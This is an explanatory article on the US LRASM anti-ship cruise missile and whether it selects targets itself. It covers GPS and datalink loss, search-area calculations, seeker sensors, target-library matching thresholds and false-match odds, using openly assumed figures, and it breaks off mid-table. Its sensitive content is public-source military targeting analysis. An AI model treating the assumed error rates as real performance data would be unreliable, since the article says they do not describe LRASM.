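# The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile and the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons

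## What the missile is and why it was built

The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, or LRASM (military designation AGM-158C), is an American cruise missile that aircraft launch against warships. It flies slower than sound, has a shape that is hard for radar to detect, and carries a 1,000-pound (450 kg) warhead. Lockheed Martin builds it for the US Navy and Air Force. Its designers wanted it to reach one chosen warship, possibly with other ships around it, even when an enemy is jamming satellite navigation and radio and no friendly aircraft can stay close enough to watch the target. A human names the ship before launch, but the missile may then have to search for it, recognise it and strike it with nobody able to step in. This raises the question of whether the human or the missile chose the target.

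Whether a person or the missile selects the target matters in practice because the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons classifies them on that basis. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Pentagon classifies LRASM as semi-autonomous, while the missile's critics consider it autonomous.

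Official descriptions of the missile have changed. DARPA's *Anti-Ship Missile Prototype Successfully Conducts First Solo Test Flight* (2013), a news release from the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, described the aim as an "autonomous" missile. The agency's later programme summary, DARPA's *LRASM*, replaces that word with "semi-autonomous". The change in wording does not prove that the design changed, because engineers often call a machine autonomous when they mean only that it runs without outside guidance, and the 2013 release may have used the word in that sense.

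### From launch to impact

Anti-ship missiles, unlike missiles aimed at buildings, have to hit a target that moves. A warship at 30 knots covers 15 nautical miles in half an hour, so the position the crew had at launch is wrong by the time the missile arrives.

An engagement starts with a cue, which is information about a target's position, movement and identity that the missile receives before or after launch. A patrol aircraft's radar, a satellite or another ship might supply it. The crew loads the cue and releases the missile, which then cruises towards the target's expected position. For most of this stage the missile is only navigating. It can use GPS and inertial navigation, which calculates position from the missile's own measured accelerations and rotations. Inertial navigation needs no outside signals, so radio jamming can't affect it, but its small errors add up over time, and GPS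 corrects them when a signal is available. Many missiles also carry a datalink, a radio connection through which a crew or a distant aircraft can send new information or orders during flight, including a fresh cue to replace an old one.

Near the target's expected position, the seeker takes over. The seeker is the sensors and software that a missile uses to detect a target and steer towards it. On older anti-ship missiles it is usually a radar that switches on late in the flight and searches for a ship-sized echo. According to the defence publisher Janes, LRASM uses a passive radio-frequency sensor to cover a wide area and an imaging infrared sensor for the last part of the flight. The first picks up transmissions from other sources without emitting any itself, and the second forms a picture from heat. In the final approach, the seeker keeps one object in view and guides the missile into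 it.

A denied environment is an area where an enemy jams or blocks satellite navigation, radio links or surveillance. This mainly affects the first half of this sequence. Fewer aircraft can get near the target, so the cue is older or vaguer. Inertial errors go uncorrected, and the datalink may carry nothing. The missile's own sensors and software have to make up for the lost outside help.

### What Harpoon could not do

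For decades the US Navy's standard anti-ship missile was Harpoon, which entered fleet service in 1977. According to Defense Media Network's *LRASM*, the United States withdrew the longer-ranged anti-ship version of the Tomahawk cruise missile in the 1990s, and had retired all but a small stock of ageing Harpoons by the time LRASM prototypes were flying.

One complaint about the Harpoon was its short range. The same article gives LRASM a range of 620 miles, nearly ten times that of the original Harpoon, which would put the older missile's range a little above 60 miles. Published figures for LRASM disagree, but even if its range is much shorter than 620 miles, a ship or aircraft had to come far closer to a defended ship to fire a Harpoon.

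The other complaint was about the seeker. Harpoon and the anti-ship Tomahawk relied on radar alone, with what Defense Media Network calls a "Kill Fido" targeting logic. It reports that more than once during the Cold War, anti-ship missiles missed or followed a decoy, then flew on and hit another vessel. It gives no dates or ship names, so the claim is hard to assess, but the mechanism is easy to understand, because a radar that searches for a ship-sized echo has little means of distinguishing one ship from another.

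Anti-ship missiles were already searching for targets on their own before LRASM. They could settle on a ship with no human watching, and sometimes it was the wrong one. LRASM's designers set out to add discrimination, the ability to tell one ship from another.

### The request from the Pacific

LRASM was a response to an urgent operational need statement from US Pacific Command, according to Richard Scott of Janes. Such a statement is a formal request for equipment that a command believes it cannot wait for. The date of the request is less certain than its origin. Pravda.ru's *500-й невидимка в строю*, a Russian article that would be weak evidence by itself, puts it in 2009. DARPA's programme summary says that the agency's own work started that year but does not date the request. A Lockheed Martin programme director quoted in Shephard Media's *Surface Navy* also says the programme started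 in 2009, and that DARPA and the Office of Naval Research, the Navy's research arm, began it "to fill an urgent need".

The Navy asked DARPA for help because it saw a threat to its ships in the Pacific from an "exotic" anti-ship system then in development in China, according to *Lockheed Snags DARPA Anti-Ship Missile Award* (2009), a news report from that summer. DARPA normally works on technology that is years from use, but here it had to produce something the Navy could field quickly. DARPA received nine proposals, including bids from Boeing and Raytheon, and Lockheed Martin won the first of two planned design awards. The missile had to fit the vertical launch tubes on American cruisers and destroyers, but the first version to enter service was for aircraft.

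DARPA's early wording already included the feature that later caused the argument. Posting on a web forum about military projects, bobbymike copied out, in *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)*, what appears to be the agency's first description of the programme, in which the agency promised "organic wide area target discrimination in a network denied environment". In military English, "organic" means belonging to the unit itself, so the phrase describes a missile that tells ships apart over a large area of sea using its own equipment, without a network.

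### A land-attack missile with a new seeker

DARPA at first pursued two designs. LRASM-B was to be a new missile with very long range and, according to Defense Media Network, hypersonic speed, but it was cancelled because of its cost and technical risk. LRASM-A, the more cautious option, was based on Lockheed Martin's existing JASSM-ER, the extended-range version of the Joint Air-to-Surface Standoff Missile, a stealthy cruise missile for attacking targets on land. LRASM-A kept the JASSM-ER's body and warhead but replaced much of the guidance, adding the ship-finding sensors, a better radar altimeter and a datalink. Arthur Mabbett, DARPA's programme manager, said his team had "taken a basic waypoint-following cruise missile and added brains to it".

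LRASM's descent from the JASSM-ER probably explains the confusion about its range. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to build air-to-ground smart munitions with sensors and satellite navigation* (2026) gives 620 miles (about 1,000 km) for the JASSM-ER, and Defense Media Network gives the same figure for LRASM. Lockheed Martin's fact sheet, as cited in Eurasia Review's *U.S. Navy Plans Ship-Killing Missiles For B-52 Fleet*, gives only "more than" 200 nautical miles (about 370 km), which doesn't rule out the higher figure. But *LRASM* (2026), by the Greek defence reporter Δημητράτος, gives 320 to 480 km as the company's range for the present missile, with the exact number secret, and adds that a newer version, the AGM-158C-3, is in development to reach about 1,000 km. The lower figures are the better guide, since there would be little point in that goal if the existing missile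 already flew so far.

### Less help from outside

According to DARPA's 2013 release, modern air defences make it hard for existing missiles to hit ships from long range. To attack a particular warship from beyond the reach of its defences, a force might have to fire several missiles at it, or rely on radar aircraft and GPS satellites that "may not always be available". LRASM was meant to depend less on GPS navigation, network links, and the aircraft and other platforms used for intelligence and surveillance.

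The official descriptions all say that LRASM depends less on GPS and datalinks, and it still carries a jam-resistant GPS receiver and a datalink that it can use when they work. The designers planned for the missile to operate in full isolation, but nothing in the public descriptions suggests that this is the normal case. It still matters for the dispute over the missile's autonomy because nobody can correct or recall an isolated missile.

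Semi-autonomous guidance algorithms let the missile use "less-precise target cueing data to pinpoint specific targets", according to *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)*, a page from NAVAIR, the command that buys the Navy's aircraft and their weapons. With a less precise cue, the missile has to search a larger patch of sea, which may contain more ships, and the more ships there are, the more depends on its software to pick out the right one. This software can be used to argue that the missile is semi-autonomous, because if recognition works, the missile can still attack the ship a human chose after losing every radio link. It can also be used to argue that the missile is autonomous, because it lets the missile sort through several ships and attack one with no human watching.

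Sources disagree about how the missile selects a target. Lockheed Martin's *LRASM Media Kit* says that LRASM engages "pre-determined targets", and in a statement at the first fielding Lockheed Martin (2018) referred to specific targets within groups of ships. Δημητράτος writes that the missile can locate the most powerful enemy ships by itself and hit them where they are most vulnerable. A missile that ranks the ships it finds and attacks the strongest is choosing its own target rather than looking for one its crew chose. The manufacturer's account deserves more trust on what the design is for, though a company selling the missile has reasons to prefer the more reassuring description. Neither account gives enough detail to establish how the software behaves.

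### From prototype to service

DARPA's demonstration ended with two flight tests in 2013, and LRASM became a formal Navy acquisition programme in February 2014. The Pentagon chose an accelerated procedure, and the Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* (2019), a partly redacted status report, cites "the urgency of need" as the reason. It describes a joint DARPA, Navy and Air Force office, a contract awarded to Lockheed Martin without competition in April 2016, and a test programme that combined developmental and operational trials to save time. It also calls LRASM an interim weapon, to serve until the Navy settled on a long-term solution. The department withheld the performance pages, so the report gives little detail on how well the missile has to find and recognise ships.

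In the June 2016 baseline, the services planned to buy 110 of these interim missiles for operational use, at an average of about $3.0 million each. By February 2019 they planned to buy 374, at about $3.8 million each. An improved version, LRASM 1.1, accounted for much of the higher price, and the increase was large enough that the law required the Pentagon to notify Congress. The Department of Defense attributed the increase to deliberate design changes "made to address capability gaps". The first production order, which Lockheed Martin (2017) announced in July 2017, covered 23 missiles for $86.5 million.

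The Air Force's B-1B bomber was the first aircraft to field LRASM, in December 2018, ten months ahead of schedule. Scott's *LRASM achieves early operational capability on F/A-18E/F* reports that the Navy's F/A-18E/F fighter followed in November 2019. In June 2026 a B-2 stealth bomber fired one at a decommissioned amphibious ship, the former USS Juneau, in an exercise north of the Mariana Islands. Hindustan Times' *US B-2 bombers equipped with LRASM* lists the F-15E, F-15EX, F-16, F-35 and P-8A patrol aircraft among those being integrated with the missile. Lockheed Martin's *Enhancing Capability and Integration* (2026) says a first phase of flight tests on the carrier-based F-35C ran from September 2024 to April 2026. In October 2026 NAVAIR announced work on the B-52 as well. The Pentagon recorded no foreign sales at the end of 2018, but the later contract for the fourth and fifth production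 lots, worth more than $400 million, included foreign customers. Australia is one of the users, and its air force reached initial operational capability in 2026 if Pravda.ru is right. Δημητράτος reports that the US Navy announced the delivery of the 500th missile on 1 December 2026, and that the Air Force plans to buy up to 11,200 LRASM and JASSM missiles combined over the next five to seven years.

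BAE Systems, which makes the missile's radio-frequency sensor, has a contract to supply it through 2028. Naval Today's *BAE Systems completes RF sensor deliveries for LRASM* (2026) reports that the company has upgraded the sensor's software without changing the hardware. Two missiles that look identical can therefore differ in what they can detect, so a test from several years ago is a limited guide to how a current LRASM would perform.

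No combat use of LRASM has been confirmed. The most likely occasion was Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began at the end of February 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *US debuts Precision Strike Missile in Op. Epic Fury in Iran* reports that US Central Command said within days that its forces had struck or sunk more than 20 Iranian warships, but it does not name LRASM among the weapons. Fletcher (2026), in *US launches Precision Strike Missiles in Iran war in first combat use*, names two weapons first used in combat during the campaign, a ground-launched ballistic missile and a one-way attack drone, and attributes the sinking of one frigate to a submarine's torpedo. Both articles date from the first week, so LRASM could have been used later. Writing nine months on, Δημητράτος mentions extensive use against Iran only for the JASSM, the land-attack missile from which LRASM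 was developed.

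## Reaching the target area without GPS or a datalink

DOT&E's *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1*, a review of LRASM by the Pentagon's operational testing office, divides the flight into two parts. The missile first flies to an "initial point" with the help of GPS. From there, its own sensors locate and identify the ship and guide the missile into it. During the first part, an enemy can jam GPS, the datalink or both. Losing GPS makes the missile's estimate of its own position less accurate, while losing the datalink means that its information about the ship's position gets older and nobody can change its orders.

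### What the crew loads before launch

Before release, the missile needs a route, an expected position for the ship and a description to recognise it by. Before the first flight tests, Lockheed Martin vice president Frank St. John told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the missile would fly to a pre-set area and then look for "its specific target autonomously". TWZ's *Land Attack Capability Axed On AGM-158C LRASM Anti-Ship Missile* (2024) says the missile uses parameters stored in its target library to classify the ships it finds. Neither account makes clear whether the loaded description fits only one ship or every ship of its class.

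People do a good deal of work before this point. According to Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy F-35C Completes First LRASM Flight Tests for Long-Range Anti-Ship Strike*, the Navy still has to detect and identify the target, clear the attack under its rules of engagement (the orders that set when forces may fire), plan the mission and supply good enough target data. Seapower's *Navy's Triton UAV to Provide Targeting for LRASM* reports a plan for the MQ-4C Triton, a large surveillance drone, to start providing targeting data for LRASM in 2024 over Link 16, a military radio network. If the drone is still watching the ship, the data could be only minutes old.

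Jamming can do harm even before launch. The missile's inertial system starts from the position that the aircraft gives it, so if the aircraft has lost GPS, the missile starts with the aircraft's position error. If the aircraft has lost its radio links, the crew has to work from the last report it received. But no decision has passed to software yet. A crew that thinks its information is too old can decide not to launch, whereas after launch any human control depends on a radio.

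### Navigating to the search area

If an enemy jams GPS on the way out, the missile keeps flying its route on inertial navigation alone and arrives somewhat off the planned point. Losing the datalink does not directly affect this step, because the route is already stored on board.

The software decides very little at this stage beyond how far to trust the satellite signal. An enemy can also spoof GPS by sending false signals that a receiver accepts as real. Spoofing could do more damage than jamming, because a missile that accepted the false position would steer off its route without any sign of a fault. The usual defence is to compare the GPS position with the inertial estimate and reject the signal if the two positions differ too much. LRASM has an anti-jam receiver, but public descriptions of the missile don't explain how it handles false signals.

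In a February 2015 test, a B-1B bomber released a prototype of the missile, which flew through preset waypoints and avoided an obstacle on its way to the target. Defense One covered the test under the headline *New anti-ship missile conducts precision strikes without GPS*, which overstates what the article supports. The article does not describe any GPS jamming during the flight, and NAVAIR claims only that the missile reduces dependence on GPS.

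### Updates from outside

Shephard Media's *ViaSat datalink for LRASM* reports that ViaSat, an American communications company, supplied the missile's radio for the test phase. The radio uses the L-band, roughly one to two gigahertz, and lets the missile communicate with the aircraft that launched it. The Department of Defense's *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare Increment 1 (Long Range Anti-Ship Missile)* (2022) lists better communications first among the aims of LRASM 1.1, the improved version that the Navy fielded in November 2023. The same report records that a new radio passed its qualification in March 2020.

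An aircraft other than the one that launched the weapon can send it updates. Kelly (2012), in *Net Enabled Weapons (NEW) Support to ASuW*, a Navy briefing on weapons with datalinks, describes 33 successful test runs that connected two airborne surveillance radars, a fighter and a glide bomb called JSOW. A surveillance aircraft sent a target update directly to a weapon in flight, which Kelly calls a first. The Navy wanted this so that the crew could fire and leave while another aircraft, further from danger, kept watching the ship. The trials did not involve LRASM, so they show only that the technique worked on a similar problem.

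When the link fails, the missile has only the cue it received at launch or in the last update. Its software must predict where the ship has gone, and the prediction gets less accurate every minute. Losing GPS matters much less if the missile still receives updates. Each update gives the ship's position on the map, so an error in the missile's estimate of its own position shifts the aim point by the same amount, but that error is usually small compared with the distance a ship can travel.

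The datalink may also connect missiles to one another. TWZ reports that LRASMs can coordinate a strike, but gives no details of what they exchange. Kelly's briefing lists what the Navy hoped to gain from weapons that communicate with each other, including shared sensor information, smaller salvos and reassignment of targets in flight. No official description of LRASM confirms that it can reassign targets in flight. If it could, a working link would give the software more to decide, since the missiles could divide the targets among themselves.

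### Going around defences that were not in the plan

Planners route the missile around the air defences they know of, but warships move, and radars that were silent during planning may switch on. According to TWZ, LRASM carries receivers that pick up an enemy's radio emissions, and it can change course by itself when a new defence appears. It can also receive warnings over its datalink. In the 2015 test, the prototype had to avoid an obstacle that the testers had put in its path, which is simpler than avoiding a warship that moves and shoots.

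Without a datalink, the missile can avoid only the defences it detects itself. If a ship keeps its radars off, perhaps because another ship is sending it information, the missile may not detect it until the two are close. Losing GPS does less harm, because the missile senses the direction of a threat relative to itself and doesn't need its exact position on the map to do so.

When LRASM reroutes, its software can choose how far to swing out and when to turn back in, even if GPS and the datalink both work. In an older missile that flies fixed waypoints, people choose the whole path. TWZ does not report whether a crew can mark areas that the missile must avoid, which would matter near neutral shipping or a coast. Changing the path is different from changing the target, and the Pentagon's definitions depend only on the target. However, a detour does affect the target indirectly, because it takes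 time and the ship keeps moving.

### How large an area the missile has to search

At the end of the route the missile has to find the ship somewhere in the area of uncertainty, the stretch of sea in which the ship may be by the time the missile arrives. In the simplest case this is a circle around the ship's last known position:

radius = ship's speed × (age of the cue at launch + flight time)

area = π × radius²

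The round numbers in this example are assumed and are not LRASM's real performance. A missile flying at 500 knots takes 24 minutes to cover 200 nautical miles. A ship at 30 knots can move 12 nautical miles in that time, so the missile has to find it within a circle of about 450 square nautical miles. If the ship's reported position was already an hour old at launch, the ship has had 84 minutes to move by the time the missile arrives. The circle's radius grows to 42 nautical miles and its area to about 5,540 square nautical miles, about twelve times as large.

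If an enemy jams GPS for the whole flight and the inertial system drifts by one mile an hour, the drift adds 0.4 miles to the radius over 24 minutes. It would have to reach 75 miles an hour to add as much as the hour's delay does.

| Assumed case | Age of the ship's last known position on arrival | Radius (nautical miles) | Area (square nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh cue, GPS working | 24 minutes | 12 | about 450 |
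| Fresh cue, no GPS | 24 minutes | 12.4 | about 480 |
| Fresh cue, 50-mile detour around a defence | 30 minutes | 15 | about 710 |
| Cue one hour old at launch | 84 minutes | 42 | about 5,540 |
| Cue one hour old, then an update 12 minutes before arrival | 12 minutes | 6 | about 110 |

When the target is a moving ship, an old cue enlarges the search area far more than losing GPS does. The last row shows why the datalink is so valuable. One message late in the flight makes the age of the original cue irrelevant and leaves a smaller area to search than a fresh cue with no update would.

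The circle is a worst case because it allows for a ship that has gone in any direction at full speed. If the cue includes the ship's course, and the crew can count on the ship staying within 30 degrees of it on either side, the area shrinks to a sixth, or about 75 square miles with the fresh cue and 920 with the old one. But a captain who expects an attack has good reason to turn, and an hour gives him more time to do it. The example also leaves out any error in the original sighting, which would increase the area in every row.

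GPS matters more when the target is a ship tied up in port. The ship isn't moving, so an old cue may still be accurate, and most of the remaining error is in the missile's estimate of its own position. GPS also matters more if it is spoofed, because a false signal could take the missile much further off course than ordinary drift would.

A larger search area also gives the seeker more ships to choose from. With one ship for every 500 square miles of sea, again an assumed figure, the missile with the fresh cue would usually find one ship in its circle, and the missile with the hour-old cue would find about eleven.

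### What a cut link takes away from people

After launch, a crew with a working link to its missile might be able to correct the aim when the target changes course, or choose a new target if, for instance, another weapon has already sunk the first ship. If a ceasefire came into force or a later report showed that the ship was a ferry, the crew could also order the missile to give up the attack, though a cruise missile can't fly home and land. If an enemy cuts the link, the crew can do none of this, and the orders given at launch stand until impact.

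Official sources do not establish that a crew can recall LRASM even when the link works. The best evidence that it can is indirect. Kelly's 2012 briefing lists in-flight updates, retargeting and "in-flight abort" among the things a networked weapon allows, and names LRASM as a candidate for the Navy's new anti-ship weapon. But the briefing describes a whole class of weapons and predates the Navy's adoption of the missile. Its trial results include the first in-flight retargeting of a networked weapon but do not mention an abort.

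Later official descriptions do not make clear what people can change after launch. The Department of Defense says that LRASM will carry out "pre-planned and variable strikes" without defining "variable." It could mean that a crew can change the target after launch, or only that a crew can set up an attack in the air instead of following a plan prepared on the ground. DOT&E describes better communications for the newest version but lists no commands that people could send over them.

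DOT&E reports that onboard sensors guide the fielded missile in its final stage, but an early remark from the manufacturer suggested much closer human control. Before the Navy had awarded a contract, Dick Tate, Lockheed Martin's programme manager for LRASM, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the missile's electronics allowed "man-in-the-loop" guidance in that stage. For other weapons, the phrase usually means that a person watches the seeker's view and can steer. TWZ uses it for SLAM-ER, an older Navy land-attack missile. Tate may have been describing an option that the designers later dropped, or one that works only with a datalink.

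The present missile can probably receive a new target position in flight, and an abort command would be a natural addition to a radio that can do that. It would still be unwise to count on recall when judging how much control people have over LRASM. The Navy's requirement in Kelly's briefing was for a weapon that was "network enabled / not network dependent", meaning that it should use a network when there is one but work without it. Engineers could build a missile that breaks off its attack whenever it loses contact, but an enemy could then defeat it by jamming the radio. A missile that meets the Navy's requirement keeps going, so a crew that has lost contact cannot stop the attack.

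### The C-3 version and the conflicting range figures

DOT&E lists the improvements in the Navy's next version, the AGM-158C-3 (C-3), as greater range, an updated target library and communication beyond the line of sight. That communication probably uses satellites. *Navy asks Lockheed Martin for artificial intelligence (AI) to double the range* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2025) reports that the C-3 can exchange information with military satellites.

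Published figures for LRASM's range differ by hundreds of miles, partly because sources mix nautical miles with ordinary miles, which are about 13 per cent shorter. Lockheed Martin gives a range of more than 200 nautical miles (about 230 ordinary miles) for the missile in general, which is consistent with the 200 to 300 miles that TWZ gives for the versions before the C-3. These versions have a much shorter range than the JASSM-ER, the land-attack missile whose body they share. Tate explained that the designers removed some of the fuel to make room for electronics. That left LRASM with about the range of the original JASSM, which he put at more than 200 miles, compared with more than 500 for the JASSM-ER.

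Military & Aerospace Electronics gives the C-3 a range of nearly 1,000 miles, but Navy budget documents quoted by TWZ specify only "JASSM-ER range", which TWZ puts at up to 600 miles. The budget documents are the better guide because they describe what the Navy is paying for. The magazine also lists a C-2 with a range of 580 miles, whereas DOT&E identifies only three versions: LRASM 1.0, LRASM 1.1 (called the C-1 in budget papers) and the C-3. The magazine attributes the extra range partly to better sensors, data exchange and artificial intelligence, which could help a missile find a ship at the end of a long flight but don't let it fly further on the same fuel. Somebody may have mistaken kilometres for miles, since 1,000 kilometres is about 620 miles, close to TWZ's estimate.

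None of this gives an exact range. The Department of Defense puts performance information in a classified annex to its status reports, and HigherGov's summary of the Navy's 2026 budget request gives only the phrase "extended range". The most reasonable estimate for the C-3 is 500 to 600 miles, and the 1,000-mile figure is best treated as unsupported.

The magazine says the C-3 uses machine learning to plan its route, tell targets apart and coordinate attacks. If true, this would matter a great deal to the argument about autonomy, but the claim needs similar caution because DOT&E does not mention machine learning among the improvements. The budget documents that TWZ quotes mention new software written in C++, but that is a common programming language and its use doesn't show how the missile recognises ships.

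The C-3 has also taken longer than planned. The Navy ordered the upgrade in June 2022. It first wanted the missile to attack targets on land as well as ships, but later dropped the land targets. In *Exhibit MYP-1, Multiyear Procurement Criteria* (2023), the Department of Defense expected the new design to enter production after a review in March 2024, and TWZ reports that the Navy had hoped to have the missile in service that year. DOT&E blames the delay on an expanded scope. In June 2026, The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Completes First Phase of LRASM F-35C Flight Science Program* (2026) still put first fielding in July to September 2026.

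Two contracts suggest the schedule was tight. Defence Blog reports a $45.9 million deal to convert ten C-1 missiles to the C-3 standard by 30 September 2026, the last day of that period. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports a separate $48.1 million order for C-3 engineering work that runs until November. The Navy planned to buy its last C-1 missiles in fiscal 2026, according to HigherGov, so later purchases depend on the C-3.

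### Why longer range makes the link and the search matter more

At constant speed, doubling the distance doubles the flight time and quadruples the area of uncertainty. In the assumed example, a missile fired from 500 nautical miles away flies for an hour. Even if the cue is fresh at launch, the ship can be anywhere within 30 miles of its reported position by the time the missile arrives, an area of about 2,830 square miles. If the cue is an hour old at launch, the radius is 60 miles and the area is about 11,310 square miles. Inertial drift at the same rate would add one mile to either radius.

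Distance also limits the ordinary datalink. Radio at these frequencies travels in a nearly straight line, so the Earth's curve eventually blocks it. An aircraft at 30,000 feet has a line of sight of a little over 210 nautical miles to something near the surface. That is barely enough for a shot from 200 miles, provided the aircraft stays high and does not turn for home. On a shot from 500 miles, the crew would lose contact with a low-flying missile well before the search began, even without jamming, unless a relay aircraft or satellite carried the signal.

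This is probably why the Navy put the longer range and the new link into the same upgrade. If an update arrives 12 minutes before the missile does, the target could be anywhere within about 110 square miles, whether the missile started 200 miles away or 500. If an enemy jams the satellite link too, the extra range makes the target harder to find, because the target has more time to move during a longer flight. At the assumed density of one ship for every 500 square miles, the seeker of a C-3 fired from 500 miles on an hour-old cue would have to find the target in an area containing about 23 ships.

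## Finding and identifying the chosen ship

When the missile reaches the search area, its sensors may find one ship or several dozen, and its software must identify the one the crew chose. DOT&E's annual report for fiscal 2017 gives the fullest official account of this stage. The missile flies towards the cue from its launch aircraft until a radio-frequency sensor "identifies and locates the target ship". It homes on that ship until its infrared seeker can detect and track it. The seeker then guides the missile to a particular point on the ship.

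### From radio signals to an infrared picture

At long range, the search depends on the ships' own transmissions. A ship's radar has to pick up a weak echo of the pulse it sends out, while a receiver on the missile needs only the much stronger outgoing pulse, so the missile can often detect the ship first. IBTimes UK's *This new anti-ship cruise missile tracks its target's own radar*, a press report relaying a Popular Mechanics article, compares this to two people in a dark room, one of whom has a torch. Switching it on helps that person see but also reveals their position.

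Radar signals also carry information about their source, because radar models differ in frequency, pulse length and the interval between pulses. A radar that guides air-defence missiles, for example, has a different pattern from a cargo ship's navigation radar. After the prototype's first flight test, BAE Systems (2013) said that the sensor detects targets "within a complex signal environment" and calculates their positions for the missile's control unit. A single reading from a passive receiver usually gives only a direction. A moving receiver can estimate distance from how that direction changes, but the company did not say whether LRASM does this.

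Active seekers, which send out their own signals, are more accurate than passive sensors, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Active seekers also tend to be heavier, to have a shorter range and to be easier for an enemy to detect. LRASM's designers seem to have accepted less accuracy at long range and relied on the infrared seeker for precision close in.

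The trade press does not always distinguish between the two types. In Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Lockheed Martin to build sensor fusion anti-ship missile* mentions the missile's "on-board radar", while *Air Force orders artificial intelligence (AI)-enabled anti-ship missiles with imaging infrared sensors* (2025) says the missile emits nothing except short, low-power datalink transmissions. Neither description is quite right if the missile uses its radar altimeter, which measures height above the sea by transmitting downwards. Janes describes the search sensor as passive, so "on-board radar" is probably a mistake.

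The imaging infrared seeker takes over close to the ship. The funnel and engine spaces may stand out in its infrared image against the rest of the hull and the sea. Defense Media Network's *LRASM Long Range Maritime Strike for Air-Sea Battle* says the seeker has "automatic scene/target matching recognition", meaning software compares the image with stored ones.

Published accounts differ on whether the missile uses this infrared picture to check the ship's identity or only to find the right spot to hit. In the 2017 report, the radio-frequency sensor identifies the ship and the infrared seeker locates aim points. Another DOT&E summary describes the two sensors as jointly locating and identifying the target, and Defense Media Network says the infrared seeker makes sure the missile attacks the correct ship. A seeker that can reject a ship that looks wrong can catch a mistake made at long range;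 otherwise, the identification rests on radio signals alone. The joint wording makes a second check more likely, but no official source confirms that the seeker can reject a ship.

The aim point depends on the type of ship, because the most damaging place to hit is different on an aircraft carrier than on a frigate. IBTimes UK gives the example of a carrier's island, the tower that holds its command spaces. DOT&E refers to a "selected" aim point without specifying who or what selects it. Defense Media Network's account of the first flight test mentions a "programmed" impact point, so people had apparently set it in advance for that test.

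### Detection, classification, identification and choice

"Finding the target" combines several tasks, and a seeker can be good at one and useless at another. One task is detection, which means establishing that something is there. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe a sensor on the ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone, that can distinguish water from anything that isn't water but cannot tell one floating object from another, so it would report a destroyer and a fishing boat in the same way.

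Classification sorts detected objects into broad types, such as warships and merchant ships. Identification narrows a warship down to a class, meaning ships built to the same design, or to one individual ship. Choice is needed when more than one ship still fits. For example, if the crew wants to attack one particular destroyer and two of its class are in the area, recognising the class is not enough to determine which one to attack.

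How far LRASM gets along this sequence is uncertain. According to Defense Media Network, it can hit specific types of ship, "potentially down to individual hull numbers", the numbers that navies give to single ships. This would be remarkable because ships of one class carry similar radars and have nearly the same outline, and the article gives no evidence for it. The Norwegian Naval Strike Missile, which is better documented, also uses an imaging infrared seeker. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, that seeker picks out features that allow it to determine a ship's class. Without better evidence, it is safer to assume that LRASM can recognise a ship's class than that it can recognise an individual ship.

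If so, the missile needs another rule when two ships of the right class are present. The software could choose the ship nearest the expected position, which is one reason a good cue still helps after the sensors have found something. It could also choose the ship that best fits the stored description, or rank the ships by value. IBTimes UK says the missile will choose a destroyer over a frigate because the destroyer is worth more.

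No official source describes such a ranking. Boulanin and Verbruggen count LRASM among the few guided munitions with some autonomy in target selection, but say details of it are "scarce". They think the Norwegian missile and Britain's Brimstone probably have rules for ranking targets, and note that these are secret. A rule that favours the expected position helps the missile find the ship its crew meant, but one that favours the most valuable ship could send it to a different ship.

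### The target library and the match threshold

The software compares what the sensors detect with descriptions stored in a target library. DOT&E confirms that LRASM has such a library but does not describe its contents. Kongsberg has been more open about its Naval Strike Missile. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the missile's operators use photographs of ships to create silhouettes and three-dimensional infrared models in a partly automatic process, and the missile carries these as a database of possible targets.

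In general, the sensors measure features of a ship, such as the pattern of its radar pulses, its length, its outline and the position of its hot spots. The software compares these measurements with a library entry and calculates a similarity score. If the score reaches a set threshold, the software treats the ship as a match.

An example with assumed scores out of 100 shows the difficulty. In clear air the target scores 88, a similar frigate 74 and a freighter 30, so a threshold of 80 accepts only the target. In haze the infrared picture is poorer and the target's score falls to 71, so the software rejects it. Lowering the threshold to 70 would bring the target back, but it would also let in the similar frigate if its score stayed at 74. Changing the threshold therefore reduces either missed targets or wrong matches at the expense of the other. Better sensors and better library entries can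 reduce both errors by moving the target's score further from those of other ships.

Requiring a ship to pass checks by two sensors has a similar effect to raising the threshold. Suppose that each sensor wrongly accepts 10 per cent of other ships and accepts the target 95 per cent of the time. If the sensors' errors are unrelated, the weapon accepts only 1 per cent of other ships. But it also accepts the target only about 90 per cent of the time, so it wrongly rejects the target about twice as often as it would with one sensor.

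The best threshold depends on which error does more harm. Far out at sea with no merchant ships nearby, a navy might accept more wrong matches in order to miss fewer warships. Near a shipping lane, it would have good reason to be stricter. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that the Norwegian missile's operators can reprogram its engagement criteria to suit different rules of engagement. They mention flight zones and minimum flight time among those criteria, but not a match threshold. Nothing published shows whether an LRASM crew can change the threshold, or whether the missile uses a single one.

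### Why a larger search area brings more false matches

Even a small error rate adds up when the missile has to reject many ships. If each ship other than the target has the same chance of a wrong match, the chance of at least one false match is:

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With an assumed 1 per cent chance of wrongly matching any one ship, the missile has a 4.9 per cent chance of making at least one false match when 5 other ships are in the area, and a 42.5 per cent chance when there are 55.

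Those numbers of ships correspond to two of the search areas calculated earlier, in busier waters with one ship for every 100 square nautical miles. The fresh cue left an area of about 450 square miles, which would hold about 5 other ships, and the hour-old cue left about 5,540 square miles, which would hold about 55. The recognition software is the same in both cases, so the higher risk comes entirely from the age of the cue. If an update 12 minutes before arrival cuts the area to 110 square miles, about one other ship remains and the risk falls to 1 per cent. A missile fired from 500 miles away on an hour-old cue would have about 113 other ships to reject and a 68 per cent chance of wrongly matching at least one.

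The next table combines the number of ships with the threshold. All the error rates in it are assumed, and none describes LRASM.

| Threshold | Chance of recognising the target | Chance of wrongly matching any one other ship | At least one false match among 5 ships | At least one false match among 55 ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 22.6% | 94.0% |
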